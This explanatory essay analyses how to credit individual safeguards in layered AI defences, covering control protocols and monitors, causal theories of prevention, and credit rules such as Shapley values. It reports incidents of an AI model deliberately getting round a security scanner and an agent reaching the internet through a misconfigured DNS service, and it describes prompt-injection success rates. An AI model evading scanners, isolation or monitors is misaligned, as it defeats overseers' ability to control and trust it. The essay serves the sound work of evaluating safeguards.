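# Measuring which safeguard prevented an AI failure

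## Layered safeguards and the question of which one worked

A layered defence is a set of protective measures arranged so that one can stop a hazard that another lets through. Engineers call this practice defence in depth. The standard example is a nuclear plant, which needs reliable equipment, surveillance of that equipment, and emergency plans in case it fails. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the practice. A company that lets an AI system write software typically trains the system to refuse harmful requests, restricts the files and networks it can reach, runs automatic checks on what it does, and asks a person to approve the riskiest steps. If a month passes without an accident, the company still does not know which of these measures was responsible, or whether it could do without one of them.

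A safeguard is any measure that can stop a harmful attempt, and a harmful attempt is an action or output that would cause a failure if no safeguard stopped it. An attempt need not be intentional; an agent that is about to delete the wrong database by mistake is making one. A safeguard catches an attempt if it would stop the attempt, and misses it otherwise, so a reviewer can catch an attempt that an earlier filter has already blocked. A leak is an attempt that every safeguard in place misses. "Layer" means the same as "safeguard", but is more convenient when the place in the sequence matters.

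### Why developers use several safeguards

No single safeguard is good enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds a weakness in each of the main ones. Content filters prevent much misuse, but some attacks get past them. Human approval is slow, and people tend to trust the machine too much. Sandboxing, which confines an AI system to a closed environment, also keeps it from doing some of the work its owners want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, reported that attackers with ten tries could still get a prompt injection (an input written to circumvent the safeguards) past leading models about half the time. They describe a defence in successive stages, which are training, checks during use, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb whatever harm gets through.

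Layers also do different jobs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that checks at the moment of action cannot fully undo the effect of poisoned information an agent took in earlier, and that limits on actions are still needed even when inputs are carefully screened. So a developer may add a safeguard as a backup for an existing one, or to cover a kind of attempt that nothing else addresses. The difference will matter when assigning credit, because a backup catches attempts that other safeguards also catch, whereas a safeguard added to cover a gap may be the only one that catches a given attempt.

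Incidents have also pushed developers towards layered safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that took several steps to get round a security scanner, and wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth, with monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applied defence in depth to every stage from training to public release.

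### AI control protocols

Training a model to behave well is a safeguard only if the training works. AI control is the part of AI safety that deals with the case where it does not. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes the field as developing protocols for AIs that may be misaligned, meaning they may pursue something other than what their developers intended. An AI control protocol is a set of permissions, monitoring and review meant to keep an AI system's work safe even if the system is uncooperative.

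A simple protocol for an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a command line, might combine four layers of safeguards. Permissions set in advance limit which files and networks the agent can access. Before any action runs, a fixed rule checks its text against a list of forbidden patterns. An AI reviewer, a second model, then reads the action and returns a verdict, and doubtful cases go to a person. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested two of these layers, using 174 pattern-matching rules and four AI judges on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. Yang assumes the agent is already compromised, and the safeguards see only the text of its proposed action.

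Yang's judges could also answer "review", which passes the action to a human, and one judge did so on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. That answer counts as a catch if a competent person then reviews the action, but Yang had no data on such a person. Changing whether "review" counts as a catch reversed five of the study's conclusions, so anyone comparing safeguards has to settle the definition before counting catches.

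Larger protocols have more stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that begins with low-compute detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages human teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

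### The multiplication argument

The usual case for layering is arithmetic. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one harmful attempt in ten. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the first safeguard. The next one misses a tenth of those, which leaves 10, and the last misses a tenth of the 10, which leaves 1. Three mediocre safeguards together leak one attempt in a thousand. In general, if the safeguards miss shares *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ of all harmful attempts, the predicted leak rate is

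*m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) calculate the combined effect of three safeguards, using unequal figures that they present as illustrative. A model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter detects 70%, and an output filter detects 50%. The shares that get past each safeguard are 40%, 30% and 50%, and their product is 6%.

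Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that one missing an attempt doesn't change the probability that the next will miss it too. A safeguard that misses a tenth of all attempts may miss a larger share of those that have already got past another safeguard, since these may well be the hard cases.

The benefit of layering safeguards depends on how independently they fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the probability stays at 0.1, and the developer with ten safeguards is ten times as likely to see a complete failure as the developer with one. Real stacks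 of safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends". The description fits because a developer can run out of independence while still adding layers.

The quantity to check is the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that two or more named safeguards all miss. It rises above the product of their individual miss rates when there is a common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail because of a shared cause. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a message in Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input filter cannot parse it, the output filter probably cannot either. Some designers try to make safeguards independent from the start. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, spreads its safeguards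 across different mechanisms, models and organisations for this reason.

### Four questions in one

Darapaneni and colleagues complain that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth is hard to state partly because "which safeguard worked?" can mean at least four things.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agent went through a badly configured DNS service, which matches names to network addresses. Automated monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1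 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

A timestamped log shows which safeguard acted first. Isolation had failed, and the monitor was the first to respond. An incident review needs the sequence to assign blame for delay, since the alarm may have come late or someone may have been slow to act on it. But acting first is a poor measure of a safeguard's worth, because it depends partly on where the developer put the safeguard. A filter placed first will catch problems that any of the others would have caught.

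A safeguard was needed to stop a particular attempt if the attempt would have caused a leak without it, with the other safeguards unchanged. A log of what happened cannot settle this alone. An engineer might have spotted the odd DNS traffic by the afternoon, but we cannot tell from the published sequence. Blame also depends on whether the safeguard was needed. An employee who switches off a monitor is careless in any case, but has caused a failure only if nothing else would have stopped the attempt. The existence of a backup makes even that verdict less simple than it looks.

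Measuring how much a safeguard lowers the failure rate takes a long run of attempts, because a single episode provides almost no evidence about a rate. Spending decisions depend on this measurement. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, and whoever pays for that will want to compare what it achieves with what the same money would achieve in human review. Safety arguments need rates too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI's ideal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. Such an argument has to support a claim about future attempts, so a list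 of past catches is weak evidence unless it comes with the number of attempts and misses.

Someone deciding whether to remove a safeguard or add another needs to know its marginal contribution, which is the rise in leaks when that safeguard is taken away and the rest stay. This figure depends on the other safeguards in place, so it can change even when the safeguard itself stays the same. After OpenAI added its two new blocks, dropping the monitor would presumably have increased leaks through that one DNS route by less than it would have on 20 September, because the new blocks also protected that route. The direct way to measure a marginal contribution is a control ablation, in which testers switch off or replace one safeguard and see what changes.

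Yang's results suggest that a safeguard's accuracy on its own is a poor answer to this last question. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions when tested alone, yet it stopped a few that such panels missed. A buyer who compared solo accuracy would therefore have chosen the cloud rules over the blocklist.

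Removing a safeguard can also have benefits. In the illustrative model of Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. A safeguard with a marginal contribution near zero may therefore do net harm. It may also be the only protection against a kind of attempt the test left out, and the leak count cannot distinguish the two cases.

### An invented example

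The figures in the table are invented. In a test, an agent makes 1,000 harmful attempts. A fixed rule and two AI reviewers, A and B, each record a verdict on every attempt. The verdict is either "stop" or "let through", with no option to refer the attempt to a human.

| Attempts missed by | Rule | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Number (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| None | catches | catches | catches | 680 |
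| Rule only | misses | catches | catches | 170 |
| A only | catches | misses | catches | 40 |
| B only | catches | catches | misses | 40 |
| Rule and A | misses | misses | catches | 10 |
| Rule and B | misses | catches | misses | 10 |
| A and B | catches | misses | misses | 40 |
| All three | misses | misses | misses | 10 |
| **Total** | | | | **1,000** |

Across all rows of the table, the rule misses 200 of the 1,000 attempts and each reviewer misses 100. These rates are plausible, since Yang's rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, counting referral to a human as a catch. If the three safeguards were independent, the leak rate would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2 attempts in 1,000, but the table has 10, five times as many.

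The example is simplified. Every attempt is equally serious, there are no harmless actions that a safeguard might wrongly block, and the agent does not change its behaviour when a safeguard stops it.

The table also contains more information than most real logs, because all three safeguards judge every attempt. Parallel recording means logging every safeguard's verdict on every attempt, even after another safeguard has stopped it. Many systems stop at the first catch. If the rule came first in such a system, the reviewers would never see the attempts it blocks, and four rows of the table (none, A only, B only, and A and B) would merge into one entry of 800 catches by the rule. The log would not distinguish the 680 attempts that both reviewers would also have stopped from the 40 that only the rule would have stopped.

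## Whether a safeguard prevented a failure that a backup would have stopped

In the invented example, the rule catches 800 attempts, 760 of which would also have been caught by at least one of the two reviewers. More logging would not settle whether the rule prevented those 760 failures, since the table already contains every verdict. The answer depends on what it means to prevent something, which philosophers have studied using a simpler case.

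### The catcher and the wall

Someone catches a ball flying towards a window. If the catch had failed, something else would have stopped the ball. Did the catch save the window? Michael McDermott introduced the case in *Redundant Causation* (1995), and John Collins discussed it in *Preemptive Prevention* (2000).

Collins, Hall and Paul describe a case in *Counterfactuals and Causation* in which Billy throws a ball at a window and Suzy catches it. Sally stands behind Suzy, ready to catch the ball if Suzy doesn't. Many people say that Suzy's catch saved the window. If a high, thick brick wall takes Sally's place, many are reluctant to say so, because the window seems never to have been in danger.

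The two versions have the same structure, since the window survives with or without the catch. Sally's inaction, one argument for crediting Suzy, cannot explain why people answer the two versions differently, because a wall does nothing either. Collins (2000) explains the difference by how far-fetched it is to suppose that the backup is missing or fails. Catchers often drop balls, but a ball getting past a sturdy wall is harder to imagine. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, adopts this suggestion and leaves the verdict open. On his account, the catch gets credit if someone is in a mood to take seriously the possibility that the ball clears the wall or breaks through it, and not otherwise.

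Even the verdict about Sally can change with how the case is described. The philosopher Tim Maudlin suggests thinking of Sally and the window as one system, a "protected window". On that description, the window was under no threat, and Suzy's catch did not save it. Collins and colleagues contrast this with a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's rock gets there first. No redescription will persuade anyone that Billy's throw broke the window. Intuitions about prevention are weaker evidence for any theory than intuitions about breakage because they are easier to change, and they are also mostly philosophers' intuitions.

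If Collins is right, the difference between a wall and a catcher is how reliable people think each one is, and people can be wrong about that. OpenAI's training environment was supposed to be a wall between the agent and the internet, but the agent sent its questions out through the DNS service.

### The paradox

Lawyers have a standard test for whether one event caused another, which is to ask whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the event. Under this but-for test, a safeguard prevented a failure if the failure would have happened without it. A safeguard that passes, with the others left as they were, is a necessary safeguard. Suppose now that an agent tries to delete a company's customer database. A filter blocks the command, and a reviewer next in line would have blocked it too. The but-for test then leads to a contradiction:

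1. A safeguard prevents a failure only if the failure would have happened without it.
2. With a working backup in place, the failure would not have happened without the filter. The same goes for the reviewer, since the filter was there.
3. So neither the filter nor the reviewer prevented the failure.
4. But something prevented it, because with no safeguards at all the database would be gone.
5. If something prevented it, it was the filter or the reviewer.

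The argument applies to any redundant defence, meaning one in which at least two safeguards would catch the attempt. It absurdly implies that if engineers added a good backup, the existing safeguard would no longer count as preventing any failures.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of redundancy. In preemption, one potential cause produces the effect and a backup never acts, as when the filter blocks the command before the reviewer sees it. In overdetermination, as Lewis uses the word, two potential causes have an equal claim to being the cause, as when two safeguards reject the same command at once. A reply to the paradox may work for only one of them.

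### Crediting the set

The contradiction disappears if the filter and the reviewer prevented the failure together. This is consistent with the but-for premise, because the database would have been lost if both had been absent. We just have to drop the assumption that one of them must have prevented the failure alone.

When two events overdetermine an outcome, Lewis thinks it unclear whether to call both of them causes or neither, but he allows that their combination can be a cause. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer argues instead that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause in its own right.

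Crediting the set supports the correct advice that an operator should not remove both safeguards. It is much less convincing for preemption, because the reviewer would share the credit equally even though the filter alone stopped the command and the reviewer never saw it. An incident review meant to establish whether the filter worked would show only that the defence as a whole worked.

### Crediting the safeguard that acted

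The alternative is to credit the filter and drop the but-for premise, which there is good independent reason to doubt. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) cites a legal example in which two fires advance on a house. Fire A burns it down, and fire B would have done so shortly afterwards. Many juries would call fire A the cause, although the house would have burned down without it. Claimants in Scots law usually have to satisfy the but-for test, but *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* (West) notes that the test can produce harsh results and that courts have sometimes relaxed it.

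If the but-for test fails, one alternative is to look at details of the outcome. Without fire A the house would have burned a little later, so the timing of the loss depended on fire A. Lewis generalises this into a theory in which a cause influences whether, when and how its effect happens. The theory is hard to apply to prevention because the effect is an absence, and Lewis points out that two absences cannot differ slightly in detail. A database that nobody deleted, for example, is in the same state whichever safeguard blocked the command.

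Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a more promising replacement. It starts from a causal model *M*, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and a context *u*, which fixes the background conditions. For the database example, let each variable be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- *T*: the agent makes the attempt.
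- *F*: the filter is on.
- *R*: the reviewer is on duty.
- *FB*: the filter blocks the attempt. This equals 1 when *T* = 1 and *F* = 1.
- *RB*: the reviewer blocks the attempt. This equals 1 when *T* = 1, *R* = 1 and *FB* = 0.
- *L*: the attempt leaks. This equals 1 when *T* = 1 and both *FB* and *RB* are 0.

Let *X* stand for one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome in question. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

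- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. In words, the supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: for some other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, and some alternative value *x*′, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. In words, if *X* had been different while the variables in *W* stayed frozen as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
- AC3: *X* is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

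The but-for test is the special case in which *W* is empty. The definition can handle backups because it lets an analyst freeze variables. Two earlier versions by Halpern and Pearl also let an analyst set other variables to values they never had, for instance by supposing that the reviewer was off duty. The 2015 version is stricter and simpler because it allows variables to be frozen only at their actual values.

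In the database example, *T*, *F* and *R* are all 1. The filter blocks the command, so *FB* = 1, *RB* = 0 and *L* = 0. To test the filter, the analyst freezes *RB* at its actual value of 0 and switches the filter off. Neither safeguard now blocks the command, so it leaks. The filter is therefore a cause of the database's survival. The reviewer is not a cause, because the filter still blocks the command when the reviewer is off duty, whichever variables the analyst freezes.

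Halpern and Pearl use the same reasoning on a military example from the philosopher Ned Hall. An escort pilot shoots down an enemy fighter that would have destroyed a bomber, and the bomber completes its mission. They add a second escort, who would have shot down the enemy if the first had not. The mission now succeeds whether or not the first pilot fires. But if the analyst holds fixed that the second pilot did not fire, success depends on the first pilot's shot, so the shot is a cause.

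Not everyone would credit the pilot even without the second escort. The shot helps the mission by preventing something that would have prevented it, a pattern known as double prevention. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that this is causation when it interrupts a preventer already at work, but not when it blocks one that has yet to begin. The enemy had not yet begun to stop the bomber, so on this account the escort's shot would seem not to be a cause of the mission's success. Similarly, an employee who kills a monitor while it is holding back an agent's command would cause the command to run, but one who switches the monitor off a week earlier would not. That may be right about causation, but it would be a strange basis for blame, since both employees left the system unprotected.

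Halpern's verdict on the filter has two difficulties. The first, which Collins notes in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, is that the frozen scenarios can be odd. To credit Suzy's rock rather than Billy's with breaking a bottle, the analyst has to imagine Billy's well-aimed rock flying at an intact bottle and failing to hit it. For the filter, the analyst imagines a reviewer who is on duty, receives the command, and lets it through. This is easy to picture with a human or an AI reviewer, but with a fixed rule that matches the command exactly, it would be close to a miracle. The second difficulty is that the definition gives the same answer in both cases, so it credits the catch in front of a brick wall as fully as the catch in front of Sally.

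The other, familiar difficulty is that crediting whichever safeguard acted first makes the cause depend on their order. If the reviewer came before the filter, the reviewer would be the cause. An incident report can avoid the dispute by recording separately that the filter stopped the attempt and that the filter was not necessary to stop it. The paradox arises only if "prevented" means both stopping an attempt and being necessary to stop it.

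### Two safeguards that act at once

Suppose instead that the filter and the reviewer receive the command together and both reject it. Freezing one verdict no longer helps, because if the analyst switches the filter off and freezes the reviewer's rejection, the database survives. The attempt leaks only if both verdicts change, so on Halpern's definition the two rejections together are the cause and each is only part of it. This is close to crediting the set, but here it follows from the definition.

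Halpern also shows that the result is sensitive to the choice of variables. In the original example, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire. If the analyst adds variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone, or both, the lightning and the match each become a full cause. The analyst can then hold "lightning alone" and "match alone" at "no", so that removing either the lightning or the match leaves no way for the fire to start. A log with fields for "filter only", "reviewer only" and "both" would do the same for the two safeguards. Halpern defends this by arguing that someone who includes such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about. Two teams can therefore disagree about what prevented the same failure simply because their logs have different fields.

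Some safeguards combine their outputs, and one of Halpern's examples fits them well. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause. If it takes 50, either amount would have been enough, and each company is only part of a cause. The same reasoning applies to a system that adds the suspicion scores from two monitors and halts an agent when the total reaches a threshold. If the scores are 100 and 60, lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 means the lower-scoring monitor is no longer a cause of the halt, even though its score is the same.

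### Degrees of responsibility

All of these verdicts sort safeguards into causes, parts of causes and non-causes. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Count the smallest number of other things, *N*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event in question. The event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*N* + 1).

An event that already passes the but-for test has *N* = 0 and a degree of 1. An event that could not have mattered under any relevant change has a degree of 0.

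In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/(5 + 1), or one sixth.

The calculation is easy for safeguards that judge an attempt side by side. If the rule and both reviewers all catch an attempt, two of them would have to miss it before the third became necessary, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If only the two reviewers catch it, each gets 1/2, and if only the rule catches it, the rule gets 1. This softens the paradox because adding a backup reduces a safeguard's responsibility without eliminating it.

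The measure is limited because it counts changes without weighting them by likelihood. A backup that usually misses this kind of attempt but caught this one by luck reduces the filter's credit as much as an excellent backup would. Duplicate safeguards are a worse problem. Suppose a developer runs the same reviewer twice and logs the runs as two safeguards. With the filter, there are now three safeguards, so the filter's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though one flaw in the shared model could disable both copies of the reviewer. A better causal model would include that flaw as a variable, and a single change would then make the filter necessary. The degree can therefore depend on whether the analyst already knows about the shared flaw.

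The degrees also need not add up to one. For example, the degrees of eleven voters with one sixth each add up to almost two. Splitting a fixed amount of credit among safeguards, over one attempt or many, therefore requires a different method.

Responsibility also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Halpern points to a companion measure, degree of blame, which accounts for the agent's uncertainty. An engineer who switches off a filter believing that the reviewer is probably broken is more to blame than one who has good evidence that the reviewer works, even if the reviewer then catches everything.

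### Whether only rates make sense

An engineer might judge a safeguard by how much it reduces risk and dismiss as pointless the question of whether it prevented a particular failure. The backup premise assumes that the reviewer would have stopped the command, but real reviewers are fallible. If the reviewer misses one such command in ten, the database would have had a 10% chance of being lost without the filter. If the backup is as reliable as a wall and fails once in a million times, the chance would have been one in a million. This view also accounts for the example of the catcher and the wall, because a catch removes more risk when only Sally is behind the catcher than when a wall is.

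The rate at which the reviewer stops failures is largely sufficient for choosing safeguards, but it can leave out facts about a single attempt. With parallel recording, the log contains the reviewer's verdict on the specific command. If that verdict was "stop", and the reviewer would return it again on the same input, the filter was not necessary this time, whatever the reviewer's average performance. If the reviewer is an AI model whose answers vary from run to run, a probability may be the best available answer even for one command, and testers can estimate it by running the model on that command repeatedly.

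Judging a safeguard by how much it changes the probability of failure can also give credit to one that did nothing. Collins and colleagues describe a neuron that is certain to fire if it receives a signal and has a 1% chance of firing without one. A second neuron sends a signal, which is lost on the way, and the first neuron happens to fire anyway. Sending the signal raised the chance of firing from 1% to just over 99%, but it did not cause the firing. Similarly, a monitor might greatly reduce the risk at the start of the day, crash at noon, and still be down at one o'clock, when an attempt fails because the target server is offline for maintenance. Anyone who saw only the monthly rates would assume that the monitor had stopped the attempt.

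### Stopping what was never a threat

The discussion so far has assumed that a harmful attempt took place. Halpern takes a case known as bogus prevention from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007). An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote saved the victim, because the coffee contained no poison.

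The two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions wrongly count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. They let the analyst suppose that the assassin used the poison, in which case the victim lives only if the antidote is there. The 2015 version allows that supposition only if the assassin's choice is part of the cause being tested, so the antidote alone is not a cause. But the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause, since changing both would have killed the victim. The antidote is therefore part of a cause, and the 2015 definition gives the same status to each of two safeguards that reject a real attack at the same time.

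Halpern removes even that by adding a requirement, developed with Hitchcock, that the imagined scenario be at least as normal as what actually happened. A world with poison and no antidote is less normal, so the antidote gets no credit. But the requirement may exclude too much when there is a real attack and a backup. Crediting the filter involves imagining that a reviewer on duty lets a harmful command through, which is arguably less normal than what happened. How abnormal that is depends on how often the reviewer makes such mistakes, so Collins's distinction between the catcher and the wall matters again.

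Halpern discusses a variant in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps wanting to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival, because with the poisoning held fixed, the victim would die without it. Only the normality requirement rules it out as a cause. A strict filter can create the same pattern without anyone intending it. For example, the filter blocks an agent's ordinary way of saving a file, the agent tries a risky workaround, and the filter blocks that too. The log records that the filter stopped a dangerous action, but the agent would not have attempted that action without the filter.

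Bogus prevention is usually a false alarm. For example, a filter blocks a command to delete a folder called "customers", which turns out to contain only test data. There was no harmful attempt, so the filter prevented no failure, though the log entry may look identical to a real catch. Harder cases lie between a false alarm and a redundant catch. Suppose the filter blocks an agent's attempt to log in to the real customer database with a stolen password that expired the day before. If the company makes passwords expire as a security measure, the expiry is a safeguard, and it would have stopped this harmful attempt if the filter had not. If the password stopped working because of an unrelated software fault, the filter had no backup. The login would have failed by luck, so it was not a harmful attempt under the definition used here. The filter did the same thing in both cases, so a count of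 blocked actions cannot distinguish them without a record of what would have happened next and why.

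## Dividing the credit over many stopped failures

Someone deciding which safeguards to pay for has to judge them over thousands of attempts rather than one. A credit rule turns the safeguards' verdicts on many attempts into one figure per safeguard. Four credit rules applied to the invented example give such different figures that the choice of rule matters more than any likely error in the data.

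In the example, the fixed rule and reviewers A and B stop 990 of 1,000 harmful attempts. ("The rule" on its own always means this safeguard.) Let *v*(*S*) be the number of attempts that at least one safeguard in the set *S* catches. The table of verdicts gives:

- *v*(rule) = 800 and *v*(A) = *v*(B) = 900
- *v*(rule, A) = *v*(rule, B) = 980 and *v*(A, B) = 950
- *v*(rule, A, B) = 990

### First to stop

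The simplest credit rule gives each stopped attempt to the safeguard that stopped it first. If *E* is the set of safeguards earlier in the sequence, safeguard *i* gets

*v*(*E* with *i*) − *v*(*E*).

If the safeguards run in the order rule, A, B, the rule gets credit for 800 failures, A for 980 − 800 = 180, and B for 990 − 980 = 10. If they run in the order B, A, rule, B gets 900, A gets 50 and the rule gets 40. The rule loses 95% of its credit even though no verdict has changed. The two reviewers have identical records, but A gets eighteen times as much credit as B in the first order and an eighteenth as much in the second. The credit each safeguard gets in a log of "who blocked it" therefore depends largely on the order in which they run.

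Like position, the test setup can distort such a log. Many AI products put a guardrail, a filter that checks incoming requests, in front of a model that can also refuse on its own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. With the same guardrail and models, the guardrail's share of refusals ranged from none to nearly all, depending on whether the harmful request arrived as text or as an image, and on which text the evaluators let the guardrail read. Zhang and colleagues point out that this share does not measure harm prevented. The model might have refused everything that the guardrail blocked.

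### Marginal contribution

A safeguard's marginal contribution, the rise in leaks without it, is

*v*(all) − *v*(all except *i*).

Removing the rule reduces the number of stopped attempts from 990 to 950, so the rule was necessary for 40 of them. Removing either reviewer reduces it to 980, so each reviewer was necessary for 10. The order of the safeguards doesn't change these counts. In total, 60 of the 990 stopped attempts had a necessary safeguard, and at least two safeguards caught each of the other 930.

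In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) recommend a version of this measure for estimating how much each variable contributes to a statistical prediction. They like its clear meaning, which is how much worse the prediction gets without the variable. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that the builders of 16 of 19 layered defences against prompt injection also measured contributions by removing or isolating components, an experiment that has its own difficulties.

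The marginal contributions of safeguards do not sum to their combined effect. Removing A or B alone allows 10 extra leaks, but removing both allows 190, because both reviewers caught the same 170 attempts that got past the rule. Once A is gone, B's marginal contribution rises from 10 to 180. A developer who removes every safeguard with a low figure at once could therefore do serious damage. If two safeguards are identical, each has a marginal contribution of zero, which Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the measure's main drawback, since a reader may conclude that neither does anything.

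### Probability of necessity

Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, turns the but-for test into a probability. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a certain event, given that both in fact happened. For a safeguard, it is the chance that a stopped attempt would have leaked if the safeguard had been off:

PN = P(leak if the safeguard were off | safeguard on, attempt stopped).

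For the rule, this is 40/990, or about 4%. For each reviewer it is 10/990, or about 1%.

These figures are right for someone who knows only that an attempt was stopped, but further evidence can change them a great deal. Pearl's procedure is to update on the evidence, remove the supposed cause from the model, then work out what would have happened. Suppose the order is A, rule, B and the log records that the rule stopped the attempt. Reviewer A must then have missed it. B would also have missed 40 of the 80 such attempts in the example, so the probability that the rule was necessary is 50%. Parallel recording would add B's verdict, which, if repeatable, would show whether the rule was necessary for that attempt.

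Most developers do not have every verdict. They may have two test arms, one with the rule on and one with it off, and a different batch of attempts in each. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts leak with the rule on and 50 of another 1,000 leak with it off. Nobody observes the same attempt in both arms, so nobody can point to the ones that the rule saved. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that the two arms still identify the probability of necessity under certain assumptions. It is then

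PN = [P(stopped | on) − P(stopped | off)] / P(stopped | on) = (0.99 − 0.95) / 0.99 ≈ 4.0%.

The arms must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The estimate also assumes monotonicity, which here means that adding the rule never turns an attempt that would have been stopped into a leak. Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's bounds give a range of 4.0% to 5.1%. At the upper end, the rule would have stopped all 50 attempts that leaked without it, but also caused 10 other leaks.

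The invented example satisfies monotonicity because a catch by any one safeguard stops the attempt. Real safeguards can interact, so they may violate it. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate a safety-critical control room, tested the same set of guardrails with different models. In one configuration, switching the guardrails on cut the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. Unless that rise is noise, the guardrails caused some attacks to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

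The groups being compared must be just as alike when the data come from ordinary use. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people who get the drug die, against 14 of 1,000 who don't, and the formula above puts the probability that the drug was necessary for a death at only 12.5%. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients all avoided it. Developers also choose where to use their safeguards. If teams switch the rule off mainly when their work is harmless, comparing them with the other teams will make the rule look less useful than it is.

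### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which several players earn something together and have to divide it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) describes a player's Shapley value as what the player adds on joining the team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could form. For a safeguard, that is its first-to-stop credit averaged over every order. The rule gets 800 in the two orders where it comes first, 80 in the two where it comes second and 40 in the two where it comes last, for an average of about 307. The same calculation gives each reviewer about 342.

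The general formula, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives in an equivalent form, groups the orders by which safeguards come before *i*. With *n* safeguards, it is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and *s* is the number of safeguards in *S*. The number of sets doubles with each added safeguard, but here there is a short cut. The Shapley value splits each catch equally among the safeguards that caught it. The rule gets a third of the 680 attempts that all three catch, half of the 80 that it catches with one reviewer, and all of the 40 that it catches alone:

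680/3 + 80/2 + 40 ≈ 307.

Ginsburgh and Zang (2003), in *The Museum Pass Game and its Value*, prove a matching result for tourist passes that admit the holder to many museums. The Shapley value divides the income from each pass equally among the museums that its holder visited. The same argument applies to safeguards. Suppose an attempt carries one unit of credit, and two safeguards catch it while a third misses it. The safeguard that missed adds nothing to any combination, so it gets no credit. The other two are interchangeable, so each gets half. Adding up a safeguard's shares over all attempts gives its Shapley value.

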